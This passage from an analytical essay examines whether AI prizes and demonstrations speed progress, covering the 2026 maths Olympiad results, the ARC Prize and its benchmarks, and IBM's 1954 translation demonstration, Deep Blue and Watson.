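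In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, each claimed full marks at the maths Olympiad, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credited Xiaohongshu with the first perfect score, while *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) credited both companies. Xiaohongshu said it received the problems only after the students had finished, and that nobody helped its model.

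Deedy Das, an investor, then gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported full marks for all four. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) noted that AI agents had graded those answers, so his results are weaker evidence than an official score. They still suggest that several companies had reached this level, whether or not they entered the contest.

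If so, the IMO mostly marked progress that the companies were making for commercial reasons. It may have influenced what they worked on. Problems whose answers a computer can check are useful for training as well as testing, and a company that wants a gold medal has an incentive to put more effort into reasoning. Xiaohongshu first entered in 2026, a year after the American companies' results made headlines, but it could have had many reasons to do so.

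The move from specialised systems in 2024 to general-purpose models in 2025 is encouraging for those who hope contests lead to general AI, but the contest, like ImageNet, would have rewarded a narrow system just as readily.

If Das's test was sound, Moonshot has already built a model, Kimi K3, that anybody can download and that can exceed the gold-medal standard. Moonshot built it to compete in a market worth far more than the AIMO Prize's $5 million. This is awkward for the AIMO Prize, but contest theory predicts it when a prize is small compared with the commercial reward.

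### Near goals and distant ones

| Contest | Goal | Top prize offered | Outcome | Strongest sign of additional work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA desert races | Drive a set course in 10 hours | $2 million | Won at the second attempt | Velodyne's sensor and a supply of trained engineers |
| Netflix | Cut one error by 10 per cent | $1 million | Won in under three years | Newcomers who beat the company's own program |
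| AIMO progress prizes | Solve as many of 50 problems as possible | About $270,000 for first place in the third round | A winner in each of the first two rounds | Published training data |
| AI XPRIZE | Use AI on a "grand challenge" | $3 million | Judges chose winners after five years | Funding for small companies |
| Loebner | Pass for a human | $100,000 | Unclaimed after 28 years | Hobbyists' chatbots |
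| GoodAI | Steps towards general AI | A share of $5 million | Two small rounds | None that can be traced |

The results fit Shieber's rule well. Teams met specific goals that were within reach in a few years, and produced something that others used. Where the goal was distant, entrants resorted to tricks or the contest faded.

Shieber's rule also limits how much time a prize can save, because somebody will probably reach a goal just beyond current technology soon anyway. If Netflix's own engineers would have needed six years to do what contestants did in three, the prize saved three years on one film-rating problem. A prize for a goal 40 years away could in principle save much more time, but there is little evidence that such prizes speed up progress.

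One way round this is to set a series of near goals that lead to a distant one, as DARPA did when it moved from an empty desert to city traffic. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), written by leading American researchers, recommended the same approach for AI as a whole. It called for organised sequences of challenges that build on one another, but insisted that they should not take money from existing basic research.

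DARPA could plan its sequence of contests because it knew what a driverless vehicle had to do. A sponsor planning a similar series towards general AI in 1991 might reasonably have chosen contests in chess, logical reasoning and hand-written grammar rules. Few people would have included predicting the next word of a text, although the models that later won gold at the Olympiad were trained on that task.

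## The ARC Prize, a contest meant to hasten general AI

The ARC Prize pays people to build programs that solve visual puzzles. One of its stated goals is to "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" (ARC Prize, 2026). François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the contest in June 2024. They thought most researchers were working on the wrong method and that a prize could persuade some to try others.

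### How an ARC task works

Chollet published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which he later renamed ARC-AGI. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In this invented task the grids have only one row, numbers stand for colours, and 0 is an empty cell:

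| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 3 3 0 0 2 | 2 2 2 0 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 5 0 4 4 0 | 0 0 0 5 5 0 |
| Test | 1 0 0 7 7 7 | ? |

In both examples, the block takes the colour of the single cell, and the single cell disappears. The answer is therefore 0 0 0 1 1 1. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and a typical task gives three examples. The solver has two attempts, and every cell in an answer must be correct.

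Chollet thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns, and that its existing skills are a poor measure of intelligence. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it for. A program might pass a law exam by memorising thousands of legal texts. To stop programs from passing ARC through memorisation, Chollet gave every task a different rule and kept some tasks secret for testing. The tasks require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children usually have by age four, such as what counts as an object.

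The tasks are easier for some people than for others. Two people who tried the original secret tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the average online worker solved 77 per cent of a public set. Developers can also prepare a system for ARC by training it on thousands of similar puzzles, because all the tasks use coloured grids and a short list of basic ideas. A system that solves every grid may be unable to do anything else, and Chollet himself regards solving ARC as necessary but not sufficient for general AI.

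### Chollet's complaint about language models

On the day the contest opened, Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had probably set general AI back by five to ten years. His reasons were that OpenAI had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that large language models, which learn by predicting text, had drawn almost everyone away from other ideas.

If he was right, Goertzel's hope of drawing money and talent into AI had backfired, because they had gone into a single method that could not produce general AI by itself.

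Chollet's evidence came from results on ARC. The best entry in the first contest, in 2020, solved 20 per cent of the secret tasks, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 solved none of the public ones. Language models grew much larger over the next four years, but the best score on the secret tasks rose only to 33 per cent. Chollet and Knoop concluded that progress towards general AI had stalled, because the models were memorising more without getting better at unfamiliar problems.

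This conclusion depends on how well ARC measures general intelligence. In the same four years, single language models learned to write code, translate and answer questions in many fields, which is progress if general AI means being able to do most intellectual tasks. Scores may also have risen slowly partly because few people were trying to solve ARC. The 2020 contest offered $20,000, and its successors in 2022 and 2023 offered $100,000 each.

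The new contest offered $600,000 to the first team to score 85 per cent, with smaller prizes for the best scores and papers. The founders required winners to publish their code, in response to secrecy at the laboratories.

### The 2024 contest and its two methods

By the time the contest closed in November, 1,430 teams had submitted 17,789 entries. A team called MindsAI raised the best score from 33 to 55.5 per cent, but nobody won the $600,000. MindsAI chose not to publish its code, so the first prize for scores went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5 per cent.

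Entrants mainly used two methods. In the older one, program search, a computer looks for a short program that solves each task. The developer supplies a list of simple operations, such as "find the largest block", "recolour" and "mirror the row". The computer tries them in different combinations and keeps any program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. In the invented task, mirroring the first row gives 2 0 0 3 3 3, which is wrong, so the computer rejects that program. When a program fits both examples, the computer runs it on the test row.

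Trying every possible program quickly becomes impractical for complicated rules. With 100 operations to choose from, there are a million possible programs of three steps and 10 billion of five steps. A language model can narrow the search by suggesting likely programs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write thousands of programs for each task and correct the most promising ones. He solved 43 per cent of the tasks in a separate hidden set, in a part of the competition that allowed commercial models.

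Test-time training makes a language model practise each task before answering it:

1. The developer starts with a trained model and makes extra examples by altering the ones in the task. In the invented task, changing every 3 to an 8 gives 8 8 8 0 0 2 → 2 2 2 0 0 0, and mirroring both rows of the first pair gives 2 0 0 3 3 3 → 0 0 0 2 2 2. The rule stays the same.
2. The model trains briefly on these examples, which slightly changes its internal values.
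3. The altered model predicts the missing grid directly, without writing a program.
4. The developer restores the original model and repeats the process for the next task.

Ordinary language models keep the same weights while they answer. Chollet and colleagues found that no system that predicted grids this way, without test-time training, scored above 11 per cent.

MindsAI had been using test-time training on ARC since 2023, so the 2024 prize did not produce the idea, though an earlier contest on the same puzzles may have encouraged it. The 2024 contest helped spread the technique, as other teams developed their own versions after hearing of MindsAI's success, and the ARChitects published theirs.

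The gain from 33 to 55.5 per cent is weaker evidence of progress toward general intelligence than it seems. ARC Prize (2024) acknowledged that the 2020 entrants had together solved 49 per cent of the secret tasks by simple program search. One 2024 prizewinner still scored 40 per cent that way. The secret set also had only 100 tasks and had not changed since 2019, so after about 10,000 attempts some entries might have fitted its quirks.

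### The contests of 2025 and 2026

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but had harder tasks, many of which combined several rules or made one rule depend on the context. ARC Prize (2025) reported that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries that year, slightly fewer than before, while the number of papers rose from 47 to 90. The winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, scored 24.03 per cent. NVIDIA (2025) identified them as its own researchers, so part of the prize went to people already employed by a large AI company.

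The 2025 winners built on the ARChitects' published entry and made large numbers of practice puzzles. According to Vahdati and colleagues, they needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24 per cent. A person needs about three, so this was far from the efficient learning that Chollet wanted to encourage.

The paper prizes produced more unusual ideas. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won first prize for a network with only 7 million adjustable values, which improves its answer in up to 16 rounds. It scored 45 per cent on the original ARC tasks and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu won third prize for a network about a hundredth of that size, which starts from random values for each puzzle and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle's examples. It scored 20 per cent on a set of the original tasks without earlier training.

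In 2026 the organisers raised the total prize money to $2 million and added a contest on ARC-AGI-3, a new set of computer games. That year's contest on ARC-AGI-2 was the last for that benchmark, so they guaranteed the grand prize to the top scorer, whatever the score, and offered a separate bonus for passing 85 per cent (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026).

Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC Prize with a score of 91.25 per cent, working with Simon Frieder's Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Vienna. Four of the 3,543 teams scored above 85 per cent. The winning team also came second of 4,923 teams on ARC-AGI-3. These figures come from the winners' own press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (Gerer, 2026).

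Better free models may explain much of the rise from 24 to 91 per cent in a year, as they did in the mathematics contests. ARC Prize (2026), an account of the first ARC-AGI-3 prizes that June, reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, credited better underlying models and the ability to process images. The team used an Alibaba model and found that its hand-built tools made the results worse. The second- and third-placed teams both used a Google model.

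### How the laboratories scored

AI companies tested their own systems on ARC without the contest's limits on computing power and internet access. In December 2024, a month after the first ARC Prize closed, OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75 per cent on the original tasks, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). A more expensive run scored 87.5 per cent, and Vahdati and colleagues put its cost at $4,500 per task.

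| Date | Tasks | Best contest entry | A leading commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% (MindsAI) | over 75% (OpenAI's o3-preview) |
| End of 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% (Sorokin and Puget) | 37.6% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | no contest running | 84.6% (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
| Rest of 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% (Chen) | over 90% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) |

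The scores within a row are not strictly comparable, because contest entries and commercial models were tested on different hidden sets. But the companies were clearly ahead until late 2026. The contest's main achievement on ARC-AGI-2 was to produce a system that matched theirs and that other people could inspect and run. Contest entries were also cheap. The 2025 winner cost 20 cents per task, compared with $2.20 for Claude Opus 4.5.

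In 2025 the company Poetiq scored 54 per cent on ARC, at a cost of about $30 per task, with software that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and correct its answers. Without the software, the same model scored 31 per cent at under $1 per task. The method also worked on another company's model, but Poetiq had designed the software for ARC.

For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers replaced the grids with unfamiliar games that have no instructions, so a player has to discover the controls and the goal by experimenting. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scoring formula divides the number of moves a capable human needed on each level by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. An AI that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 scores 1 per cent, and the score is capped at 100 per cent even if the AI beats the human. A low total can therefore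 mean that a system finished many levels slowly.

Every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the games came out in March 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) described how models mistook the new games for old ones such as Tetris, then wasted moves following the wrong rules.

Scores rose quickly after that, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it can remember between moves:

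| Model | Official or Standard harness | Harness with the company's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness) |

In July, OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent had surprised it, because the model had already solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise its older notes when they grew too long. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that such features were fair if they were available to all customers and had not been developed for the benchmark.

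The two scores that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* published for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September should be kept apart for the same reason. In the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness, where Astra scored 99.9 per cent, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The Standard score is better for comparing models, because all models play under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score shows what Astra can do with features available to its users. Part of the gap comes from different reasoning settings, but with the same setting the scores were still 62.7 and 98.6 per cent.

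Some harnesses are less general. Researchers at Duke University built one by hand that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1 per cent on a game they knew, but the model scored zero with it on an unfamiliar game.

### Who learned from whom

Most of the evidence that the contest influenced the field comes from its organisers. They reported that at least seven well-funded startups had changed their priorities to work on ARC, and that several large companies had begun internal projects. They did not name any of these companies or say what work the startups had given up. If those startups were already trying to build general AI, the prize redirected their effort, as its founders intended, but did not add to it. Chollet and Knoop wanted to turn the contest into a permanent foundation, so they had reason to think well of its results.

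Outside accounts are not always a useful check. Vahdati and colleagues write that the 2024 contest "catalyzed rapid progress" after years of scores below 20 per cent. But MindsAI had already reached 33 per cent in 2023, so the contest began from a higher level than their account suggests.

The organisers also claimed partial credit for a shift in opinion towards systems that search for answers. Their examples were AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics that appeared in July 2024, about six weeks after the contest opened, and OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September, about three months after it opened. The contest may have helped people see why these systems mattered, but they came out too soon for it to have inspired them. The companies were already building them when it opened, and Reuters had reported on a reasoning project at OpenAI, called Q*, in November 2023.

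There is little sign that the laboratories later adopted the winners' methods. In the 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues expected test-time training to take a couple of years to reach commercial systems, because it was harder to build into them than program search. The organisers predicted that companies would adopt the check-and-correct loops that entrants used in 2025, but o1 and o3 were checking their own reasoning before then.

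Ideas and tools clearly passed from AI companies to entrants too. Greenblatt used GPT-4o, the ARChitects started from an NVIDIA model, and Guillermo Barbadillo, another winner in 2024, used one from Alibaba. Entrants also learned from each other, as the founders had hoped. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined their own program search with the 2025 winners' published code and reached 31.53 per cent. The two parts used different methods, which shows how an open contest can bring together approaches that a single company might not.

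Some laboratories have trained on ARC puzzles. When o3 made its breakthrough, ARC Prize disclosed that OpenAI had trained the tested version on three-quarters of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since Chollet published those tasks for training, but it makes the result weaker evidence that o3 can handle unfamiliar problems.

The organisers found a more telling sign in 2025, when they gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids written as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the correct ARC colours. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) took this kind of evidence to mean that leading models were fitting the benchmark, which was possible despite the secret test tasks because the public tasks were so similar. They could not tell whether the companies had done this on purpose or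 how much it had raised the scores. Four leading laboratories had a reason to fit the benchmark, because they had begun to publish their ARC scores when releasing new models.

If fitting to the tasks explained all the progress, scores should have collapsed whenever the tasks changed, and at first they did fall. In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues found that systems of every type scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on the original tasks, and inferred that the systems shared a fundamental weakness in combining rules. By July, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reported a model scoring above 90 per cent on both. Either the weakness was less fundamental than it looked, or more training could hide it. Astra's progress on hidden games in a completely new format is better evidence of a general improvement, though companies could practise on the public games.

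In 2024, contestants and laboratories were most likely both using ideas already in circulation. Researchers had studied automated program search for decades, and Yu Sun and colleagues had proposed a form of test-time training for image recognition by 2020. Since 2024, the benchmark has probably influenced what laboratories train on more than the winning entries have influenced how they build models.

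### Did language models delay general AI?

Later results count against much of Chollet's claim, because if language models were a detour, the breakthrough on his benchmark should have come from another approach. Only six months after he made the claim, a language model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering passed 75 per cent on the benchmark. The best contest entries also started from language models.

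Chollet sees o3 as a break with the language models he had criticised, because it adapts to a task while working on it. He called its results "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". GPT-4o, a large model without this kind of reasoning, had scored only 5 per cent, which supports his view. His prediction that bigger models alone would not solve ARC held up well. But the earlier models were still useful, because OpenAI needed a capable language model before it could teach one to reason. Money from the rush into the field had paid for such models.

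The size of the supposed delay is also a problem, because the rush cannot have delayed progress on ARC for longer than it had been going on. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022. Even counting from GPT-3, the delay in reaching o3's December 2024 score could have been at most about four and a half years. Chollet was talking about general AI, not his puzzles, so a longer delay remains possible, but ARC was his main evidence for it.

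His complaint about secrecy is more convincing. When a laboratory hides a method, others must spend time rediscovering it. The contest could not fully prevent secrecy even among its own entrants. MindsAI gave up a prize in 2024 to keep its code private, at least for that year. Nobody has measured how much time researchers lose to such secrecy.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny network somewhat supports his other complaint, that researchers neglected alternatives. It has about a thousandth as many adjustable values as the model the ARChitects used, and it came fairly close to their 2024 score on the original tasks. A project that small doesn't need a large laboratory, so someone might have found the method years earlier if more people had been looking. But the network handles only the kinds of puzzle it trains on, and it has not yet led to a system that can do much else.

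## IBM's demonstrations: machine translation, chess and Jeopardy!

The ARC Prize began in 2024, so it is too early to judge its lasting effects. IBM took part in three older demonstrations whose effects can be traced over a decade or more: a translation program in 1954, the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997 and Watson in 2011. All three impressed the public, although each system could do only one kind of task.

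### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences, and the English came out almost at once. The next day the story was on the front page of *The New York Times*. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, considers it probably the most influential publicity that machine translation has ever had.

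The idea for the machine translation demonstration came from Léon Dostert, who had designed the simultaneous interpretation system for the Nuremberg trials. He attended the field's first conference in 1952 as a sceptic and left as an enthusiast, convinced that machine translation needed a practical demonstration. He took the idea to an acquaintance, Thomas J. Watson of IBM. IBM later named its quiz computer after the founder of the family firm.

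The program had about 250 dictionary entries for word stems and endings, with no more than two English meanings each, and six rules. Codes attached to each entry told the computer which rule to use. It translated the start of a sentence about angles like this:

| Russian entry | Stored English | What the rule does | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Copies the word | magnitude |
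| ugl- | coal, angle | Checks the next ending, and *-a* selects the second meaning | magnitude angle |
| -a | of | Puts "of" in front of the previous word | magnitude of angle |

With the ending *-ya*, the same stem would have become "coal".

The program's rules used only neighbouring entries, and the sentences included no questions or negatives. Most of the 60 or so sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, so a larger dictionary would have let the program translate more sentences of the same kind. About 20 covered subjects such as law and military affairs, and the reporters liked these best. But the team had written dictionary entries specially for these 20, so translating them was no evidence of how the program would handle new text.

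Newspapers mentioned how small the experiment was. They also printed Dostert's forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might be translating several languages in important fields.

### Why the government paid

Hutchins thinks Dostert mainly wanted to attract research money, and that he succeeded. But Georgetown received no official support until June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration.

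The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which had been interested in machine translation since 1951, provided much of that money. *Machine Translation* (Borel, 1960), a CIA official's statement to Congress, describes how the agency asked the Defense Department about Dostert's project in early 1955. Defence officials replied that they would be very interested once the feasibility of such a device was firmly established, but could not authorise any funds. The demonstration was supposed to settle that question, but a year of publicity had not persuaded them.

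Soviet researchers may have been easier to persuade. They had read about the demonstration, and by early 1956 they had a prototype that worked in much the same way. According to Hutchins, people at the time thought this Soviet interest had prompted the American grant. If so, the demonstration helped bring in American money indirectly, by encouraging Soviet research.

The government also had reasons to fund machine translation that were unrelated to the demonstration. Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* cites a 1948 study that found a third of non-English scientific papers were in Russian, a language few American scientists could read. *The Dostoevsky Machine in Georgetown* (2016), by the historian Michael Gordin, presents machine translation partly as a response to the rapid growth of Soviet science.

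The best record of the spending comes from ALPAC (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which the funding agencies had set up to review the field. ALPAC (1966) lists $19.8 million in government support, including some Navy money from 1953. The Air Force, the largest funder, increased its spending from $400,000 in the 1956 budget year to $800,000 in 1958 and $1.5 million in 1959, the first budget year to begin after the launch of Sputnik. The timing suggests that Sputnik may have done more for machine translation than Dostert's demonstration, though other causes could explain the increase.

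Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, puts the true total nearer $12 million to $13 million, because the committee counted projects outside the field and Air Force money that probably paid for computer equipment. Dostert (1957), in *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research*, wrote that machine translation had seemed premature or even fanciful only five years earlier but had since become respectable. The demonstration presumably contributed to that change, and some of the spending probably would not have happened without it, though the Cold War would probably have led to some funding for translation research anyway.

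### The report that ended the boom

John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who later compared speech recognition to turning water into gasoline, chaired ALPAC. His committee concluded that useful machine translation was not in sight and that the government did not need it. The Air Force's system, with people correcting its output, cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 for contract translators. Another government service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 a month.

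The committee printed some of the 1954 sentences next to the output of newer systems and pointed out that the 1954 sentences were easier to read. It called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the comparison was unfair because the 1954 program only had to translate sentences its makers had chosen, while the newer systems worked on ordinary scientific text. The demonstration had helped raise money for the field, but it later made the newer systems' results look worse.

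Substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. Hutchins cautions that people can exaggerate the report's effect, since Georgetown's money had run out in 1963 and some projects elsewhere continued into the 1970s. The boom also produced working systems. Georgetown's program went into service at a nuclear laboratory in Tennessee and a European research centre in Italy. Peter Toma, who left the Georgetown project in 1962, built a system that led to SYSTRAN, one of the most widely used translation programs of the following decades.

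ALPAC thought the most important result was in linguistics. Computers that analysed ordinary sentences had revealed ambiguities that linguists had not noticed, and the committee doubted that the "revolution" in linguistics would have gone far without this work. Hutchins thinks many linguists would now dispute that.

Translation research eventually contributed to general AI. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, and first tested it on translation. But little of that progress came from Georgetown, whose researchers abandoned the 1954 approach within months of receiving their grant. The later work built on statistical methods that IBM's speech researchers began applying to translation in the late 1980s. Their program learned from records of the Canadian parliament in English and French, without hand-written grammar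 rules.

The boom and the cut together therefore probably did not advance machine translation overall. The boom started research when computers were too small for the methods that later worked. After the cut, the United States lost trained people and two decades of steady work. That loss may have been smaller than it looks, because groups in Europe and Japan kept working through those years and mostly still wrote rules. More American money after 1966 might have produced more rule-based systems.

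### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Its main designers, Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, had worked on chess computers as students at Carnegie Mellon University before IBM hired them in 1989. Kasparov easily beat their earlier machine, Deep Thought, that same year. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes how the team spent seven years preparing for a return match. The team lost that match in 1996 and won the next one in 1997.

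A chess computer looks ahead through possible moves and replies, gives each resulting position a score, and assumes that its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for it. In this invented case, higher scores are better for the computer:

| Computer's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| B | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The computer plays B. If it examines B first, it can reject A as soon as it reaches the −1.0, without examining the other reply. Such shortcuts save a lot of computation when a program searches many moves ahead. Deep Blue had 480 custom chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second. Its engineers, with help from grandmasters, had tuned the thousands of features it used to score positions, such as the safety of the king.

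IBM gained worldwide publicity. It also won the $700,000 winner's share of the purse, but it had put up the money itself. Hsu, Campbell and their colleague Joseph Hoane won another $100,000 from a prize that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had offered since 1980 for the first program to beat a world champion. The Fredkin Prize may have encouraged them as students, but it could not have paid for years of salaries and custom chips.

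IBM turned down a rematch and retired Deep Blue. In 2006 a commercial program, Deep Fritz, beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on an ordinary computer. Without Deep Blue, a computer would therefore have beaten a reigning champion at most about nine years later. Its chips were of little use for anything but chess. But the match helped lead to Watson, because an IBM executive later remembered the publicity and looked for another game.

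### Did chess divert AI research?

Some AI researchers had expected much more from a champion chess machine. *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?* (Ensmenger, 2011) quotes Herbert Simon's 1958 prediction that a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated "to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use because it is cheap, simple and quick to breed.

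John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", liked the comparison but thought researchers had wasted the opportunity. McCarthy (1989) complained in a draft paper that chess programming had become a sport and a business and had rarely pursued scientific goals. Deep Thought had just beaten a grandmaster, but only by doing millions of times as much computation as its opponent. Researchers still had not explained how people choose well after considering so few moves. Battles (2010), in *Chess Match (11)*, quotes McCarthy's later comparison of chess programmers to geneticists who had "organized fruit fly races" and bred flies to win them.

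Ensmenger (2011) argues in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that the choice of chess had important and unintended consequences for AI in the 1970s, much as geneticists' choice of the fruit fly affected which questions they asked. Tournaments rewarded deeper searches, which helps explain the concentration on search that Raji and colleagues describe.

Chess did give the field a reliable measure of progress, which it had badly lacked. Dr. Dobb's defends the game for this reason, since every tournament player has a numerical rating and a program can earn one too. Monty Newborn, who organised many of the tournaments, also believed that competition eliminated bad ideas and helped good ones survive into the next generation of programs.

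McCarthy acknowledged some scientific results. In a passage from *AI as Sport* (1997), his review of Newborn's book on computer chess, reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, he credits Barbara Liskov with an insight into how people learn endgames. She showed that chess books teach the reader to recognise whether one position is better than another, rather than giving a complete procedure for winning. McCarthy thought AI would need such comparisons.

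The harm to AI as a whole also seems limited. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, AI researchers increasingly lost interest in chess once programs relying on fast search began to dominate in the 1970s. Many of those who left chess studied something else. McCarthy's complaint is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why computer chess taught AI so little than as evidence that chess delayed general AI.

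### Why IBM chose a quiz

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes Watson's development in the podcast episode *And the winner is…Watson!* In 2004 Charles Lickel, an IBM executive, was in a restaurant when the other customers crowded around the televisions to watch Ken Jennings extend his winning streak on *Jeopardy!* Lickel remembered Deep Blue and wondered whether a computer could win this game too. Nobody at IBM took up the idea until David Ferrucci agreed to lead the work.

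Jeopardy! was hard for computers but suited them better than it appeared to. Language Log's *Jeopardizing Valentine's Day* pointed out on the day of the broadcast that most clues ask for a single fact, often say what kind of thing the answer is, and need no conversation. Researchers had worked on such questions for years, partly with government money, and had held regular contests. Outsiders could hardly follow the scoring in those contests, but anyone could understand a victory over Jennings, and Language Log considered the choice of game the real stroke of genius.

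The prospect of a televised match changed what IBM's researchers worked on. Ferrucci told Marcus that the researchers were used to writing and publishing separate algorithms, and that some were worried about taking on something so hard. He asked them not to publish for about four years and to judge every idea by whether it helped the whole system play better. Without the match, most would probably have continued with smaller projects on language and search, so the match added at least the work on the combined system.

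Watson's cost is uncertain. The estimate of $1 billion that circulated in 2011 is hard to reconcile with the size of the team. Ferrucci planned for 25 to 30 researchers over about four years, or 100 to 120 person-years. Even at $500,000 a year each, including overheads, that is $50 million to $60 million. Computers, other staff and marketing would add to this, but they would have to cost many times as much as the research for the total to reach $1 billion. The effort was at least as large as the 50 to 100 person-years that Goertzel thought would be enough for human-level AI.

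### How Watson found an answer

IBM called Watson's design DeepQA, for deep question answering. Marcus uses a $600 clue to explain it. The clue says that in cell division, mitosis splits the nucleus and cytokinesis splits "this liquid" cushioning the nucleus. Watson handled it in four stages:

1. It broke the clue into parts and identified the kind of answer required, in this case a liquid.
2. It searched its stored text and databases for possible answers. For a single clue it could produce as many as a thousand, such as cytoplasm, blood, organelle and chromosome.
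3. It looked for evidence about each candidate. Separate programs checked, for example, whether the candidate was a liquid and how closely passages about it matched the clue.
4. It combined all the evidence into a confidence level for each candidate, put them in order, and pressed the buzzer only if it was confident enough in the first one.

The last stage used machine learning. Watson compared its scores with the correct answers to thousands of old clues and learned how much weight each kind of evidence deserved. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a program multiplies the type score by 3 and the passage score by 4, adds them and subtracts 4. A standard formula, 1/(1 + *e*^−total), turns the total into a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent:

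| Candidate | Is it a liquid? | Do passages match? | Total | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytoplasm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 91% |
| Blood | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Organelle | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 29% |

Watson would answer "cytoplasm" without understanding what a cell is. It combined many kinds of evidence and used about eight machine-learning models in sequence. Small groups could add new components without rebuilding the rest, because the learning stage determined whether each one helped.

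The first version of Watson took two hours to answer a question. IBM cut this to a few seconds by running the searches on many processors at once. The team also found that Watson did about 10 percentage points worse on clues from the mid-1980s onwards than on earlier ones, because the writers' style had changed. The drop was enough to reduce Watson from a potential champion to an ordinary good player, and the team had to work hard to recover from it. A system that struggled with newer clues in the same quiz was far from able to handle unfamiliar tasks.

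### The match

Watson finished the two games with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Brad Rutter with $21,600. The match was closer than these totals suggest. Ferrucci had estimated beforehand that Watson had a 25 to 28 per cent chance of losing, and late in the second game Jennings was ahead of Watson in that game's score. Watson then found a Daily Double, a clue on which a player can bet, and answered it correctly.

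Watson was certain to win before it answered the last question. It bet $17,973, so a wrong answer would still have left it with $41,201 over the two days, $1 more than the most Jennings could have reached.

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game, when it answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Its confidence was low, so it had bet only $947. Chicago, the correct answer, was its second choice.

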